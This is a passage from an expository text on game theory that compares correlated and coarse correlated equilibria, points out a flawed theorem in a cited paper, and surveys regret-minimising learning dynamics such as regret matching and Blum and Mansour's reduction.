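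When a player's fixed-action regret is negative, its size is the amount she gains by following the plan instead of always playing her best single action. Row would give up as much as 4/3 in payoff per draw to keep access to the mediator, yet she would disobey a third of the recommendations if she could. If both players disobeyed whenever they expected to gain from it, each would have an expected payoff of only 8/3.

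The game's only CE is (top, left), which pays each player 3. Top always pays Row more than bottom, and left always pays Column more than center, so no CE recommends bottom or center. Against either left or right, top pays Row more than middle, so no CE recommends middle either. Against top, left pays Column more than right. A mediator can therefore raise both payoffs from 3 to 4 only if the players commit in advance.

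### Where the two tests disagree and where they agree

Moulin and Vial's plan recommends bottom a third of the time, although top is better for Row whatever Column does. A CCE can even recommend only strictly dominated actions. Suppose two friends each go to one of two cafés and get 2 if they meet. Each can take a slow or a fast route to either café, and the fast route is worth an extra 0.5. The mediator tosses a coin to choose the café and tells both to take the slow route. Each gets 2 by obeying. A friend who instead commits to one action before hearing the recommendation does best with the fast route to either café, which gives 0.5 + 2/2 = 1.5. The fixed-action regret is −0.5, so the plan is a CCE, but each friend could always gain 0.5 by taking the fast route to the recommended café.

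A small positive fixed-action regret can be misleading in the same way. In the number game, Row could win every time by adding one to her recommendation, so her correlated regret is 1. If she always played the same number, she would win only one time in N, so her fixed-action regret is 1/N.

The two measures are equal when the players randomize independently, since both are then the gain from switching to a best response. The CCEs among product distributions are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

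The tests also agree if every player has only two actions, j and k. The total gain from always playing k is Rᵢ(j, k) + Rᵢ(k, k), and the second term is zero because it compares k with itself. Each condition for a CCE is therefore the same as an obedience inequality, so every CCE of Chicken or of the crossing with three drivers is a CE. The two measures can still differ in size. In the Chicken plan that with probability 2/3 tells both drivers to stop and otherwise tells both to go, the fixed-action regret is 2/3 and the correlated regret is 4/3.

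In two-player zero-sum games, a CCE gives the players the same payoffs as a Nash equilibrium. The argument for CE still applies because it relies only on each player's option to refuse the mediator and play a strategy that guarantees the value of the game.

Allowing CCEs that are not CEs can also add outcomes without raising any firm's average payoff. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. In the only CE, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose a mediator picks one firm at random to produce 3 and tells the other to produce 5. The price is always 4, so each firm earns 12 or 20, an average of 16. A firm that opts out before hearing its recommendation faces an average output of 4 from its rival, so it can earn at most 16 on average. The plan is therefore a CCE. But a firm told to produce 3 knows that its rival will produce 5, and it would earn 12.25 instead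 of 12 by producing 3.5. A firm told to produce 5 would earn 20.25 instead of 20 by producing 4.5. The gain is 0.25 in both cases, so the correlated regret is 0.25.

No CCE of this market raises profits. If M is the average total output, the two firms' gains from accepting a plan add up to at most −(9/8)(M − 8)², so both firms accept only if M is 8, and then each earns 16. Forges and Ray report that coarse correlation substantially improves outcomes in other duopoly and public goods models that Moulin and others studied in 2014.

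### A theorem that confuses the two tests

*Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (Fang, Deshwal and Yu, 2025) uses the name "correlated regret" for the weaker measure. It studies a coordinator, such as a routing app, that doesn't know the players' costs and has to learn a good plan from their feedback. The game is convex. Each player picks a point from a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The player's cost is a convex function of that point, so the cost of an average of two points is at most the average of their costs.

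Fang and colleagues define player i's correlated regret under a distribution μ as

rᵢ(μ) = E[fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] − min_y E[fᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ)],

where fᵢ is the player's cost and E is the average over μ. The alternative y is a single point, chosen before any recommendation arrives, so rᵢ is fixed-action regret with costs in place of payoffs. Their definition of correlated equilibrium, however, is the usual one, in which no rule that responds to recommendations can lower a player's expected cost.

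According to Theorem 1, μ is a correlated equilibrium if and only if rᵢ(μ) ≤ 0 for every player. Every correlated equilibrium does satisfy this condition, because no player can gain on average by following a rule for changing their recommended action, and always playing y is one such rule. The converse is false, and Moulin and Vial's game is a counterexample.

The game becomes a convex game if each player chooses a mixed strategy and the cost is the negative of the expected payoff, because this cost is linear in the player's own mixed strategy. The mediator recommends the same three pairs of pure actions as before, with probability 1/3 each. No fixed mixed strategy does better than the best fixed action, so rᵢ is −4/3 for both players. The theorem then implies that the plan is a correlated equilibrium, but it is not, because Row lowers her average cost by 2/3 if she plays top whenever she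 hears "bottom" and obeys otherwise.

The error is in inequality (8) of the proof. Fang and colleagues take an arbitrary rule σ and, for each combination x₋ᵢ of the others' actions, average the points σ(xᵢ) that the player would choose when the others play x₋ᵢ. By convexity, playing this average does at least as well as following σ. They then conclude that the best single point does at least as well as the average. This does not follow, because the average changes with x₋ᵢ and the minimum over y covers only fixed points.

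In the example, Row's rule leads her to play top when Column plays left, middle when he plays center, and top when he plays right. This earns her (3 + 7 + 4)/3 = 14/3, whereas the best fixed action earns 8/3. Inequality (8) therefore fails, because it would require 8/3 to be at least 14/3. The proof works if the players' actions are independent, because the averaged point is then the same for every x₋ᵢ.

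The theorem also fails when each player picks a number and the costs are strictly convex, as in the market with two firms. The plan that splits a total output of 8 into 3 and 5 gives rᵢ = 0 for both firms, although each could gain 0.25 by changing its output after seeing its recommendation.

### How an average can hide a violation

Fang and colleagues' regret, rᵢ, can be negative, and Moulin and Vial's plan has a value of −4/3. Fang and colleagues state that it is never negative, and they rely on this when they define an approximate correlated equilibrium. The coordinator fixes a finite list of joint actions and chooses the weights that minimize the average of rᵢ over the players. Because a negative value for one player can cancel a positive value for another, an average near zero does not guarantee that every player's regret is small.

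The following game shows that minimizing the average regret can even select a worse plan. Both players choose A or B. Row gets 10 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 from A and 0 from B, whatever Row does. Always recommending (A, A) is a correlated equilibrium with zero regret for both players. Now suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin between (A, A) and (B, B). Row gets 10 by obeying and would get 5 from either fixed action, so her regret is −5. Column would gain 0.5 by always choosing A, so his regret is 0.5. The average regret is −2.25, the lowest that any plan can achieve. Minimizing the average therefore leads the coordinator to give up an exact correlated equilibrium for a plan that isn't even a CCE.

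Taking the largest regret instead of the average would prevent this, since one player's negative regret could no longer offset another's positive regret. It would still test only for CCE.

### The road network experiment

Fang and colleagues tested their method on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, which has 24 nodes and 76 links. Two or four players each send a fixed amount of traffic from an origin to a destination. The cost of using a link rises with the total traffic on it, and each player's cost is measured as a multiple of the trip's cost in an empty network.

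The coordinator first selects 10 joint traffic assignments with two players, or 15 with four, using a heuristic that aims to make them as different from one another as possible. The paper calls these basis actions. The coordinator then proposes weights for them, and each player reports how much it would save by always using its best fixed assignment. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the reports so far and uses it to choose the next weights, balancing low predicted regret against uncertainty.

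Over ten simulations, the players' regrets fell consistently within relatively few rounds. In the four-player game, the heuristic's basis actions led to regrets about a tenth as large as random basis actions did.

Fang and colleagues report each player's regret separately, so cancellation between players does not hide violations. If every player's regret is low, the distribution is an approximate CCE, meaning no player could do much better by settling on one traffic assignment in advance. But users of a routing app see their route before they drive. Whether they would follow it depends on correlated regret, which the experiment did not measure.

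The difference could matter for a list of this size. If a player's assignment is different in each of the ten basis actions, that player can tell from the recommendation which basis action the coordinator drew, and therefore what everyone else will do. If this holds for every player, private recommendations reveal as much as public announcements. The distribution is then a correlated equilibrium only if every basis action with positive weight is a Nash equilibrium.

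Correlated regret would also be a weighted average of the regrets at the individual basis actions, so its average over players would be lowest with all the weight on one basis action. Mixing basis actions could lower the fixed-action regret but not this average. To measure correlated regret, the coordinator would have to ask players how much they could save after each recommendation, not just how much the best fixed assignment would save.

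### Deviation classes between the two tests

Fixed-action regret and correlated regret are both cases of Φ-regret. For any set Φ of deviation rules, a player's Φ-regret is the most the player can gain from a rule in Φ, and a distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if no player has positive Φ-regret. Φ-regret is fixed-action regret if Φ contains only the rules that always play one action, pairwise regret if Φ contains only rules that change a single response, and correlated regret if Φ contains every rule. Adding rules to Φ can make the equilibrium condition stricter but never looser.

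In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) define an equilibrium as a distribution together with a set of deviations for each player. They study games with several moves, where a deviation can also depend on the stage of the game. Their example is a driver who gets directions through a city. The driver might ignore the directions after reaching some district, ignore them only until reaching it, or ignore them at a single intersection. Each kind of deviation leads to a different equilibrium concept. They prove that none of the computationally manageable concepts covers all the others.

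Intermediate classes of deviation rules are useful when players have so many actions that guarding against every rule is computationally hard. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (2008), analyze a range of regrets between the fixed-action and swap versions. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*, allow rules that apply a linear function to the recommended point. The resulting equilibria lie between CE and CCE and can be computed efficiently.

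Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, build deviations from a penalty function f on the player's set of actions. On hearing the recommendation x, the player moves to the point y that minimizes

f(y) + ½ × (distance from x to y)².

The player looks for a point with a low penalty f but prefers not to move far. If f is zero at one point and infinite everywhere else, the player always plays that point, so proximal regret is at least as large as fixed-action regret. If f is constant, the player obeys the recommendation, so proximal regret is never negative.

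Proximal regret detects the problem with Moulin and Vial's plan. Represent top, middle and bottom by the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance between any two of them is 2, and moving adds half of that, 1, to the penalty. Let the penalty be 0 at top, 0.1 at middle and infinite everywhere else. A player who hears "bottom" compares 1 for top with 1.1 for middle and plays top. A player who hears "middle" compares 0.1 for staying with 1 for top and stays. The rule therefore changes only the response to "bottom", and the player gains 2/3 by following it.

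The same construction works for any switch from one pure action to another. So if the recommendations are pure actions, a distribution with no positive proximal regret is a correlated equilibrium.

Proximal rules cannot exchange two actions j and k, because the penalty would have to be at least 1 lower at k than at j and also at least 1 lower at j than at k. In the Chicken plan that tells both drivers to stop with probability 2/3 and both to go with probability 1/3, a driver would like to do the opposite of every recommendation. This is an exchange, so the proximal regret is only 2/3, half the correlated regret.

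A class smaller than the set of all rules can still rule out bad outcomes. Cai and colleagues discuss first-price auctions with fixed valuations where at least three bidders share the highest valuation. A CCE of such an auction can give the item to a bidder who values it less, but a CE cannot. They point out that a class of linear rules is enough to guarantee an efficient result, and proximal rules cover that whole class.

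Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, show that in convex games every CE is a proximal equilibrium and every proximal equilibrium is a CCE. They also show that CE and proximal equilibrium coincide for distributions with finite support. To prove this second result, they show that for any finite list of recommendations and any target for each, some proximal rule moves every recommendation the same small fraction of the way to its target. Since costs are convex, moving a fraction α of the way saves at least α times as much as moving all the way. So if any rule is profitable, some proximal rule is too.

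Fang and colleagues learn distributions with finite support, so their Theorem 1 would be true for these distributions if it used proximal regret. But α can be very small, so a distribution whose proximal regret is slightly above zero can have a much larger correlated regret.

With continuous costs, the two concepts also coincide if every player picks a number from an interval, even when the support is infinite. In two dimensions they can differ. Soleymani and colleagues prove this with a mediator who recommends the same random point X of a disk to two players. In one such game, the disk has radius 1, and a player's cost is the dot product of their own point with the other's point rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise. If both obey, each player's cost is zero because X is perpendicular to its rotated copy. Choosing one point in advance and ignoring the recommendation does no better on average,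 because X is equally likely to lie in any direction.

A player can do better by playing the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from X. This saves the distance from X to the center, which averages 2/3. Proximal rules can't achieve any of this saving. Under such a rule, the player's displacement at each point is the gradient of some function Ψ. The player's total saving around a circle is proportional to the total change in Ψ along it, which is zero because the path ends where it began.

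### What the axioms say about the choice

Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, compares CE and CCE by asking which rules for selecting a set of plans in every finite game satisfy certain principles. Several principles are the same for both concepts. The rule must select at least one plan for every game, vary continuously with the payoffs and accept every mixture of the plans it selects. It must also be consistent, so if it selects a plan in two games with the same actions, it must select that plan in any weighted average of the two games. This is because players who would obey under either set of payoffs should obey when they are unsure which set applies.

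The two concepts differ in how they treat clones, which are actions of one player that always give every player the same payoffs. Suppose Row gets 1 for playing top against left or bottom against right, and 0 otherwise, while Column always gets 0. The mediator always recommends top to Row, and recommends left or right to Column with equal probability. Row gets 1 half the time and can do no better. Now suppose Row also has a copy of top. If the mediator chooses between top and its copy independently of Column's recommendation, Row learns nothing from the choice and is still willing to obey.

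Suppose instead the mediator recommends (top, left) with probability 1/2, (top, right) with probability 1/6 and (copy, right) with probability 1/3. When Row hears "copy", she knows Column will play right, and she gains 1 by switching to bottom, so her correlated regret is 1/3. Her fixed-action regret is still zero, because each fixed action matches half the time, and so does following the recommendations.

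Brandl proves that CE is the only concept that satisfies the shared principles, treats clones alike when they carry the same information, and never recommends an action if another action is always better. CCE is the only concept that satisfies the shared principles, treats clones alike whatever information they carry, and gives positive probability to any action that beats all of a player's other actions. No concept satisfies the stronger versions of both requirements. Treating clones alike whatever information they carry makes sense if players commit in advance or ignore what a recommendation reveals, but not if they use that information.

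Chicken illustrates part of Brandl's proof for CE. Suppose a rule selected the plan in which both drivers always stop, although Row would gain 1 by going. Take a second game in which Row gets 10 if both go and 0 otherwise, and Column always gets 0. Both stopping is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and Brandl shows that any rule satisfying the principles must select every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. By consistency, the rule must also select the plan in the even average of the two games. There, Row gets 3 from stopping and 3.5 from going if Column stops, and 1 from stopping and 5 from going if Column goes. The plan therefore tells Row to stop when going is always better, which the principles forbid.

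Consistency and the acceptance of mixtures require the rule to select every CE, including implausible ones, so they exclude stricter concepts such as correlated perfect equilibrium. Brandl suggests weakening these two principles to characterize such refinements. Nash equilibrium satisfies every principle on the list for CE except the acceptance of mixtures. Whether Nash equilibrium and CE are the only concepts that satisfy the other principles is still an open question.

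## How repeated play drives correlated regret down

When players repeat the same game many times, the frequencies of the action profiles they play form a distribution. If each player learns from past play in a suitable way, this distribution becomes an approximate correlated equilibrium without a mediator.

### From a history to a distribution

Suppose the two drivers in Chicken play (top, left), (top, right) and (bottom, left) on three successive days. Each of these profiles occurs a third of the time, so their frequencies match Aumann's one-third distribution. In general, let a(1), …, a(T) be the profiles played over T rounds. The empirical distribution P assigns each profile the fraction of rounds in which it occurred.

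Player i's correlated regret over the T rounds is the most that the player could have gained in total by applying one deviation rule f to their own past actions, with everyone else's past actions unchanged:

max over f of Σₜ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ(t)), a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t))].

Rounds with the same profile contribute the same amount, and the profile a occurred T × P(a) times. Grouping the rounds by profile turns the sum into

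T × Σₐ P(a) × [uᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)].

The sum over a is the expected gain from f when a mediator draws from P, so the regret over T rounds is T × Rᵢ(P). Blum and Mansour state as a theorem that if this regret is at most R for every player, P is an R/T-correlated equilibrium. For example, if no player's regret exceeds 50 after 1,000 rounds, P is a 0.05-correlated equilibrium. Rᵢ(P) approaches zero as long as total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

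If the players randomize, one can instead average the product distributions they used in each round. The same calculation applies, with expected payoffs in place of actual ones. Ipsen and Skoulakis include a proof that, with high probability, the empirical distribution of the actions the players draw is also an approximate correlated equilibrium after enough rounds.

In each round the players choose independently, given what they remember, but the average over rounds can still be correlated because they all respond to the same past. If the drivers take turns, one goes and the other stops each day, and the average over days is the same distribution that the traffic light produces. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the common history as a natural coordination device.

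Regret over time is calculated with the others' actions held fixed, although Column might have driven differently on later days if Row had gone instead of stopping. It also doesn't account for patterns in time. If the three-day cycle above repeats forever, both drivers have zero regret, because going whenever she stopped would gain Row 1 on one day of each cycle and lose her 2 on another. But she could gain by going only on the first day of each cycle. Blum and Mansour also cover comparisons that apply only to selected rounds. With N actions, M ways of selecting rounds and K deviation rules, their method has regret at most of order √(TN log(MK)) for every combination of selection and rule.

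### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, regret matching, needs very little calculation. After t rounds, let Dₜ(j, k) be the average gain per round that a player would have made by playing k every time they played j. This is the pairwise regret of the empirical distribution. If the player's last action was j, the next action is

- k, for each k other than j, with probability max(Dₜ(j, k), 0)/μ;
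- j again, with the remaining probability.

The constant μ must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating j. For a player with m actions and payoffs between −M and M, any μ above 2M(m − 1) is enough. In Chicken this bound is 14, but no switch gains more than 2, so μ = 4 also works.

Suppose both drivers go in the first round and crash. Each would have gained 2 by stopping, so each switches to stopping with probability 2/4. Say that Row switches and Column does not:

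| Round | Profile | Row's average gain from switching | Column's average gain from switching | Chance that Row switches next | Chance that Column switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (bottom, right) | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | (top, right) | −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | (top, right) | −4/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 2, Column compares his payoffs from going in both rounds with what he would have got by stopping. Stopping would have gained him 2 in the crash and lost him 1 in round 2, an average gain of 1/2. He probably keeps going, and after round 3 neither driver has a reason to switch. They play (top, right) from then on. Row's only remaining regret is the 2 she lost in the crash, so after t rounds her correlated regret is 2/t and Column's is zero.

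If Column had switched in round 3, both drivers would have stopped. Row would have kept stopping for a while, because going would have lowered her payoff by 2 in round 2 and raised it by only 1 in round 3. Column would have switched back to going in round 4 with probability 1/12. The longer both keep stopping, the larger the average gain from going. Each driver's chance of switching climbs toward 1/4, so one of them eventually goes.

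The drivers must have some chance of repeating their actions. If they always switched when another action looked better, then after a crash both would stop, then both would go and crash again, repeating this forever. Each would average a payoff of 3, with a correlated regret of 1.5. Hart and Mas-Colell show the same failure in a coordination game. When each driver has some chance of not switching, one eventually switches while the other does not, which breaks the cycle.

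A player who uses regret matching needs to know their own payoffs and everyone's past actions, but not the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version for players who do not know the game at all. It uses the rounds in which the player chose action k to estimate the payoff k would have given.

### What converges

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, if every player uses regret matching, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. For any ε > 0, there is a round after which the distribution always lies within ε of some correlated equilibrium. That equilibrium may change over time, so the distribution may drift around the set without converging to a single point.

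They also show that if the empirical distribution is a correlated equilibrium from some round on, play stays at one profile forever, because no player has positive regret and so nobody switches. The frequencies therefore either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or leave the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often. They can never converge to a distribution that gives every profile positive probability and satisfies all the obedience inequalities strictly, because they would then eventually stay inside the set.

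This theorem requires everyone to use the procedure. An opponent who knows that Row uses regret matching can keep Row's regret positive. A variant of the procedure works against any opponents. The player builds a Markov chain that moves from j to k with probability proportional to the positive part of Dₜ(j, k), and then plays its stationary distribution instead of starting from the last action. With this variant, both drivers would stop for certain in round 2, after the crash. Each would then have a total gain of 2 from replacing "go" with "stop" and of 1 from the reverse, so each would stop with probability 2/3 in round 3.

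The variant works for the same reason as the elementary existence proof for correlated equilibrium. The player's total gains from every switch, with negative totals set to zero, form a vector. Under the stationary distribution, the next round's gains, weighted by these totals, sum to zero on average whatever the other players do, so the next round's gain vector is on average perpendicular to the vector of totals. By Pythagoras's theorem, each round then increases the squared length of the vector of totals by at most the squared length of that round's gain vector, on average. The length therefore grows no faster than √T, and the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T. In Chicken, one round's gain is at most 2, so the expected correlated regret after T rounds is at most √(8/T), or 0.1 after 800 rounds.

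Hart and Mas-Colell derive the result from a 1956 theorem of David Blackwell, which covers any player trying to steer an average of vectors toward a convex set. They note that no method can guarantee a faster rate against arbitrary opponents. Even if the opponents repeat a fixed mixed strategy, chance fluctuations in their play produce errors of order 1/√T.

### Calibrated forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1997 paper *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* had already described a procedure that leads to correlated equilibrium. Each player forecasts the others' actions before every round and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that over the rounds in which a player makes a given forecast, the frequencies of the others' actions approach that forecast.

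Suppose Row sometimes forecasts that Column will stop with probability 0.5 and sometimes with probability 0.8. When the forecast is 0.5, she stops, because her expected payoff is 4 from stopping and 3.5 from going. When it is 0.8, she goes, because her expected payoff is 5.6 from going and 5.2 from stopping. If her forecasts are calibrated, Column stopped on half of the days when she stopped and on 80 percent of the days when she went, so she would not have gained by consistently replacing either action with the other. If he had stopped on only 60 percent of the days when she forecast 0.8, her average payoff on those days would have been 4.2 from going and 4.4 from stopping, and she would regret having gone.

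Several forecasts may lead a player to the same action. Merging the rounds with those forecasts creates no regret, for the same reason that players remain willing to obey when their signals are merged into recommendations.

Regret matching does not use forecasts, and players do not have to best respond, since they may switch to any action that would have done better. Hart and Mas-Colell still regard their stationary variant as close to Foster and Vohra's result, because the calibrated forecasts are also based on regret.

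### One learner for each action

Many simple methods reduce fixed-action regret. Exponential weights, a widely used one, gives each action a weight that grows by a constant factor for every unit of payoff the action would have earned, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why such a method has to randomize. If an opponent can predict the learner's choice, he can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1 in every round. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, exponential weights keeps the average fixed-action regret over T rounds below 2√(ln N / T).

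Low fixed-action regret does not guarantee a correlated equilibrium. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to each player. Suppose Row and Column alternate between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors). Row averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have been worse because of the ties, so her fixed-action regret is exactly zero over each complete cycle. But whenever she played paper, Column played scissors, and rock would have earned her 1 instead of −1. Replacing paper with rock gains her 2 in half of the rounds, so her correlated regret is 1 per round. Column's regrets are the same.

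Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any method with low fixed-action regret into one with low correlated regret. The player runs N copies of it, one for each action, and in every round does the following:

1. Copy j proposes a mixed strategy qⱼ. One can read it as the answer to the question of what to do instead of j.
2. The player finds a mixed strategy p such that drawing an action j from p and then an action from qⱼ gives the distribution p again. This is the stationary distribution of the Markov chain with the rows q₁, …, q_N.
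3. The player draws an action from p and observes what every action would have paid.
4. Copy j receives these payoffs multiplied by pⱼ, the probability with which the player used j.

In Chicken, suppose the copy for "stop" proposes going with probability 0.3 and the copy for "go" proposes stopping with probability 0.6. As in the existence proof, the player then stops with probability 2/3. If Column stops half the time, the player's expected payoff is 4 for stopping and 3.5 for going. The "stop" copy receives two-thirds of each of these payoffs, and the "go" copy receives one-third.

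The proof adds up the copies' guarantees. Copy j does almost as well on its share of the payoffs as any fixed action, including the action f(j) that a deviation rule f substitutes for j. The payoffs of the actions f(j) on those shares, summed over j, equal what the player would have earned by following f. The copies' own payoffs sum to what the player actually earned, because p is stationary. The player's correlated regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' fixed-action regrets.

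This sum looks as if it should be N times the regret of one copy, or about N√(T log N). But the copies share the rounds. If copy j has total weight Tⱼ, its regret is about √(Tⱼ log N), and the weights add up to T. The sum is largest when the weights are equal, which gives a bound of order √(TN log N). Hartline puts the average regret at no more than 2√(N ln N / T) for payoffs between 0 and 1. The following numbers of rounds guarantee an average regret of 0.1:

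| Number of actions | Fixed-action regret | Correlated regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 921 | 9,210 |
| 1,000 | 2,763 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5,526 | 5.5 billion |

Players may see only the payoff of the action they chose, like the driver in Blum and Mansour's example who learns the travel time only on the route she took. Such a player can estimate the payoff of the chosen action by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of having chosen that action, and use zero as the estimate for every other action. These estimates are noisy but correct on average. With this feedback, Blum and Mansour's method needs on the order of N³ log N / ε² rounds to reach an ε-correlated equilibrium.

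The extra rounds also protect the learner against manipulation. Hartline describes results on an opponent who knows the learner's method. If the learner has low correlated regret, the opponent can't earn more than he would by openly committing to a strategy and letting the learner best respond to it. He can earn more than that against some learners with low fixed-action regret.

### Faster learning when everyone uses the same method

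The limit of 1/√T applies when the others may do anything. If all the players use the same gradual method, their strategies change slowly, and so do the payoffs that each of them faces. An optimistic method exploits this by treating the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. In optimistic exponential weights, the weight of action j after round t is multiplied by

exp(η × [2uₜ(j) − uₜ₋₁(j)]),

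where uₜ(j) is what j would have paid in round t and η is a small step size. The latest payoff counts twice, and the method removes the extra copy one round later.

*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-player General-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2022) used this method inside Blum and Mansour's reduction. It proved that when all players use the resulting algorithm, each player's correlated regret over T rounds grows no faster than a power of log T. The distance from equilibrium, ε, therefore falls roughly like 1/T. The best earlier rate was T to the power −3/4. The proof had to show that the stationary distributions also change smoothly. Later that year, *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues) reduced the growth to log T, with a method that also keeps regret to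 order √T against hostile opponents.

Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.001 takes a million rounds at the rate 1/√T and about 9,000 at the rate (log T)/T. But the constants depend on the number of actions N, and the faster method's bound contains a factor of N^(5/2). With two players and 100 actions each, the faster method's guarantee is better than Blum and Mansour's only after about 50 billion rounds.

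Setting η in most of these methods requires knowing the size of the payoffs. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) removed this requirement in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*. Their players adjust the step size to what they have observed and limit the influence of payoffs far larger than earlier ones. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant then leaves play unchanged, but the bound is larger by a factor of √n for n players.

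Ipsen and Skoulakis show how much the rate can matter in first-price auctions with bids in steps of 1/k. If every bidder uses Blum and Mansour's method, the average revenue comes within about 3/k + ε of the second-highest valuation after roughly k⁵/ε² rounds. If n bidders use an optimistic method, roughly k²n/ε rounds can be enough. For two bidders, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 10¹⁴ and 2 million rounds, which would take about 3,000 years and half an hour at one auction per millisecond.

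### Many actions in few rounds

All these guarantees require at least about N rounds. Blum and Mansour asked whether a player could need fewer rounds if judged by their mixed strategies instead of the actions they draw. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein showed that this is possible, as did Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues independently in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*. For any fixed ε, the number of rounds needed grows only like a power of log N, with an exponent of order 1/ε.

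These methods run K learners at different speeds. Learner 1 updates its mixed strategy every round, learner 2 every H rounds, learner 3 every H² rounds, and so on. Each learner restarts after H updates. In each of H^K rounds, the player uses the average of the K learners' current strategies.

Let Vₖ be the total payoff from playing the best single action in each block of H^k rounds. Then V₀ is the payoff from playing the best action in every round, and V_K is the payoff from playing the best single action throughout. Learner k has low fixed-action regret within every block of H^k rounds, so it earns nearly Vₖ. It also keeps its strategy constant for H^(k−1) rounds at a time. A deviation rule would turn that strategy into another one that is constant over the same rounds, which can earn at most Vₖ₋₁. The gain from deviating is thus at most about Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ. Averaging these bounds over the K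 learners cancels the intermediate terms and leaves (V₀ − V_K)/K, which is at most T/K. The player's average correlated regret is therefore at most 1/K plus the small fixed-action regret of the learners.

The number of actions N affects only H, which has to be proportional to log N, but the number of rounds T equals H^K. For a regret of 0.1, Peng and Rubinstein's settings are K = 20 and H = 1,600 ln N. With 1,000 actions, this comes to about 10⁸¹ rounds, compared with 2.8 million for Blum and Mansour's method. Peng and Rubinstein's method needs fewer rounds only when the player has more than about 10¹⁰⁷ actions. Games with many moves can have that many, because each action is a complete plan. For example, a player who faces 360 yes-or-no decisions has more than 10¹⁰⁷ plans.

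Both groups proved that the exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable in general. Against a suitable payoff sequence fixed before play begins, any learner needs either about N/ε² rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε. In Peng and Rubinstein's version, regret over T rounds is at least of order T/log T when N is large enough, so reaching an average regret of ε takes a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε.

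Regret here is measured on the players' mixed strategies. A player who plays a thousand rounds, spreading their play over a million actions, will hardly ever draw the same action twice. A deviation rule could then replace each drawn action with the best reply to the one round in which it occurred, so the drawn actions can have large regret even if the mixed strategies have almost none. The approximate equilibrium is therefore the average of the product distributions over the rounds, not the list of profiles the players drew.

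Dagan and colleagues' version works with any learner that has low fixed-action regret, even if the learner has infinitely many actions. This proves that approximate correlated equilibria exist in some infinite games where their existence was unknown. For fixed ε, they also show that players who see only their own payoffs need fewer rounds than before, about N if logarithmic factors are ignored.

### Using the structure of the game

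The 2023 lower bounds allow arbitrary payoffs and unrelated actions. Much of the work since has asked which kinds of structure avoid them, and *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) stresses that they apply in the absence of structure. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) considers a player who picks a number from an interval and whose cost is a convex function of it, as when a firm chooses its output. There are infinitely many actions, but neighboring ones have similar costs. The paper reduces the regret over T rounds from order T^(2/3) to order √T, up to logarithms. The T^(2/3) bound follows from earlier work on actions in several dimensions. Ignoring logarithms and constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 now takes 10,000 rounds instead of a million.

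*The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) studies another kind of structure, in which only r of the N actions matter but the player does not know which. The method keeps a list of candidate actions, adds actions that would have been good replies, and runs a learner with low correlated regret on the list. The regret is of order √(Tr³ log r), which does not depend on N.

*Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) shows that the exponential lower bound still holds when each action consists of d yes-or-no choices and payoffs are linear in those choices. A compact description of the actions is therefore not enough on its own to avoid the bound.

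Players can also guard against a smaller set of deviation rules. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, consider players who choose a point in a d-dimensional convex set and deviations that apply a linear function to that point, possibly with a constant shift. Their method has regret of order d√T, compared with d⁴√T for the only earlier efficient method, and they prove that no method can do better in general. The method must first transform the set, which may be slow. It also protects the player from manipulation without having to guard against every possible deviation rule.

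*Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) gives evidence that learning speed is limited even when players cooperate, whereas the 2023 lower bounds involve a hostile environment. After T rounds, the average of play is a mixture of at most T product distributions. If equilibria that mix only a few product distributions are hard to compute, then players with limited computing power cannot reach an equilibrium in few rounds, even if they know the whole game and agree on a plan in advance. This limit can apply only when ε is small, because for fixed ε the 2023 methods find such mixtures quickly.

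### Which equilibrium the players reach

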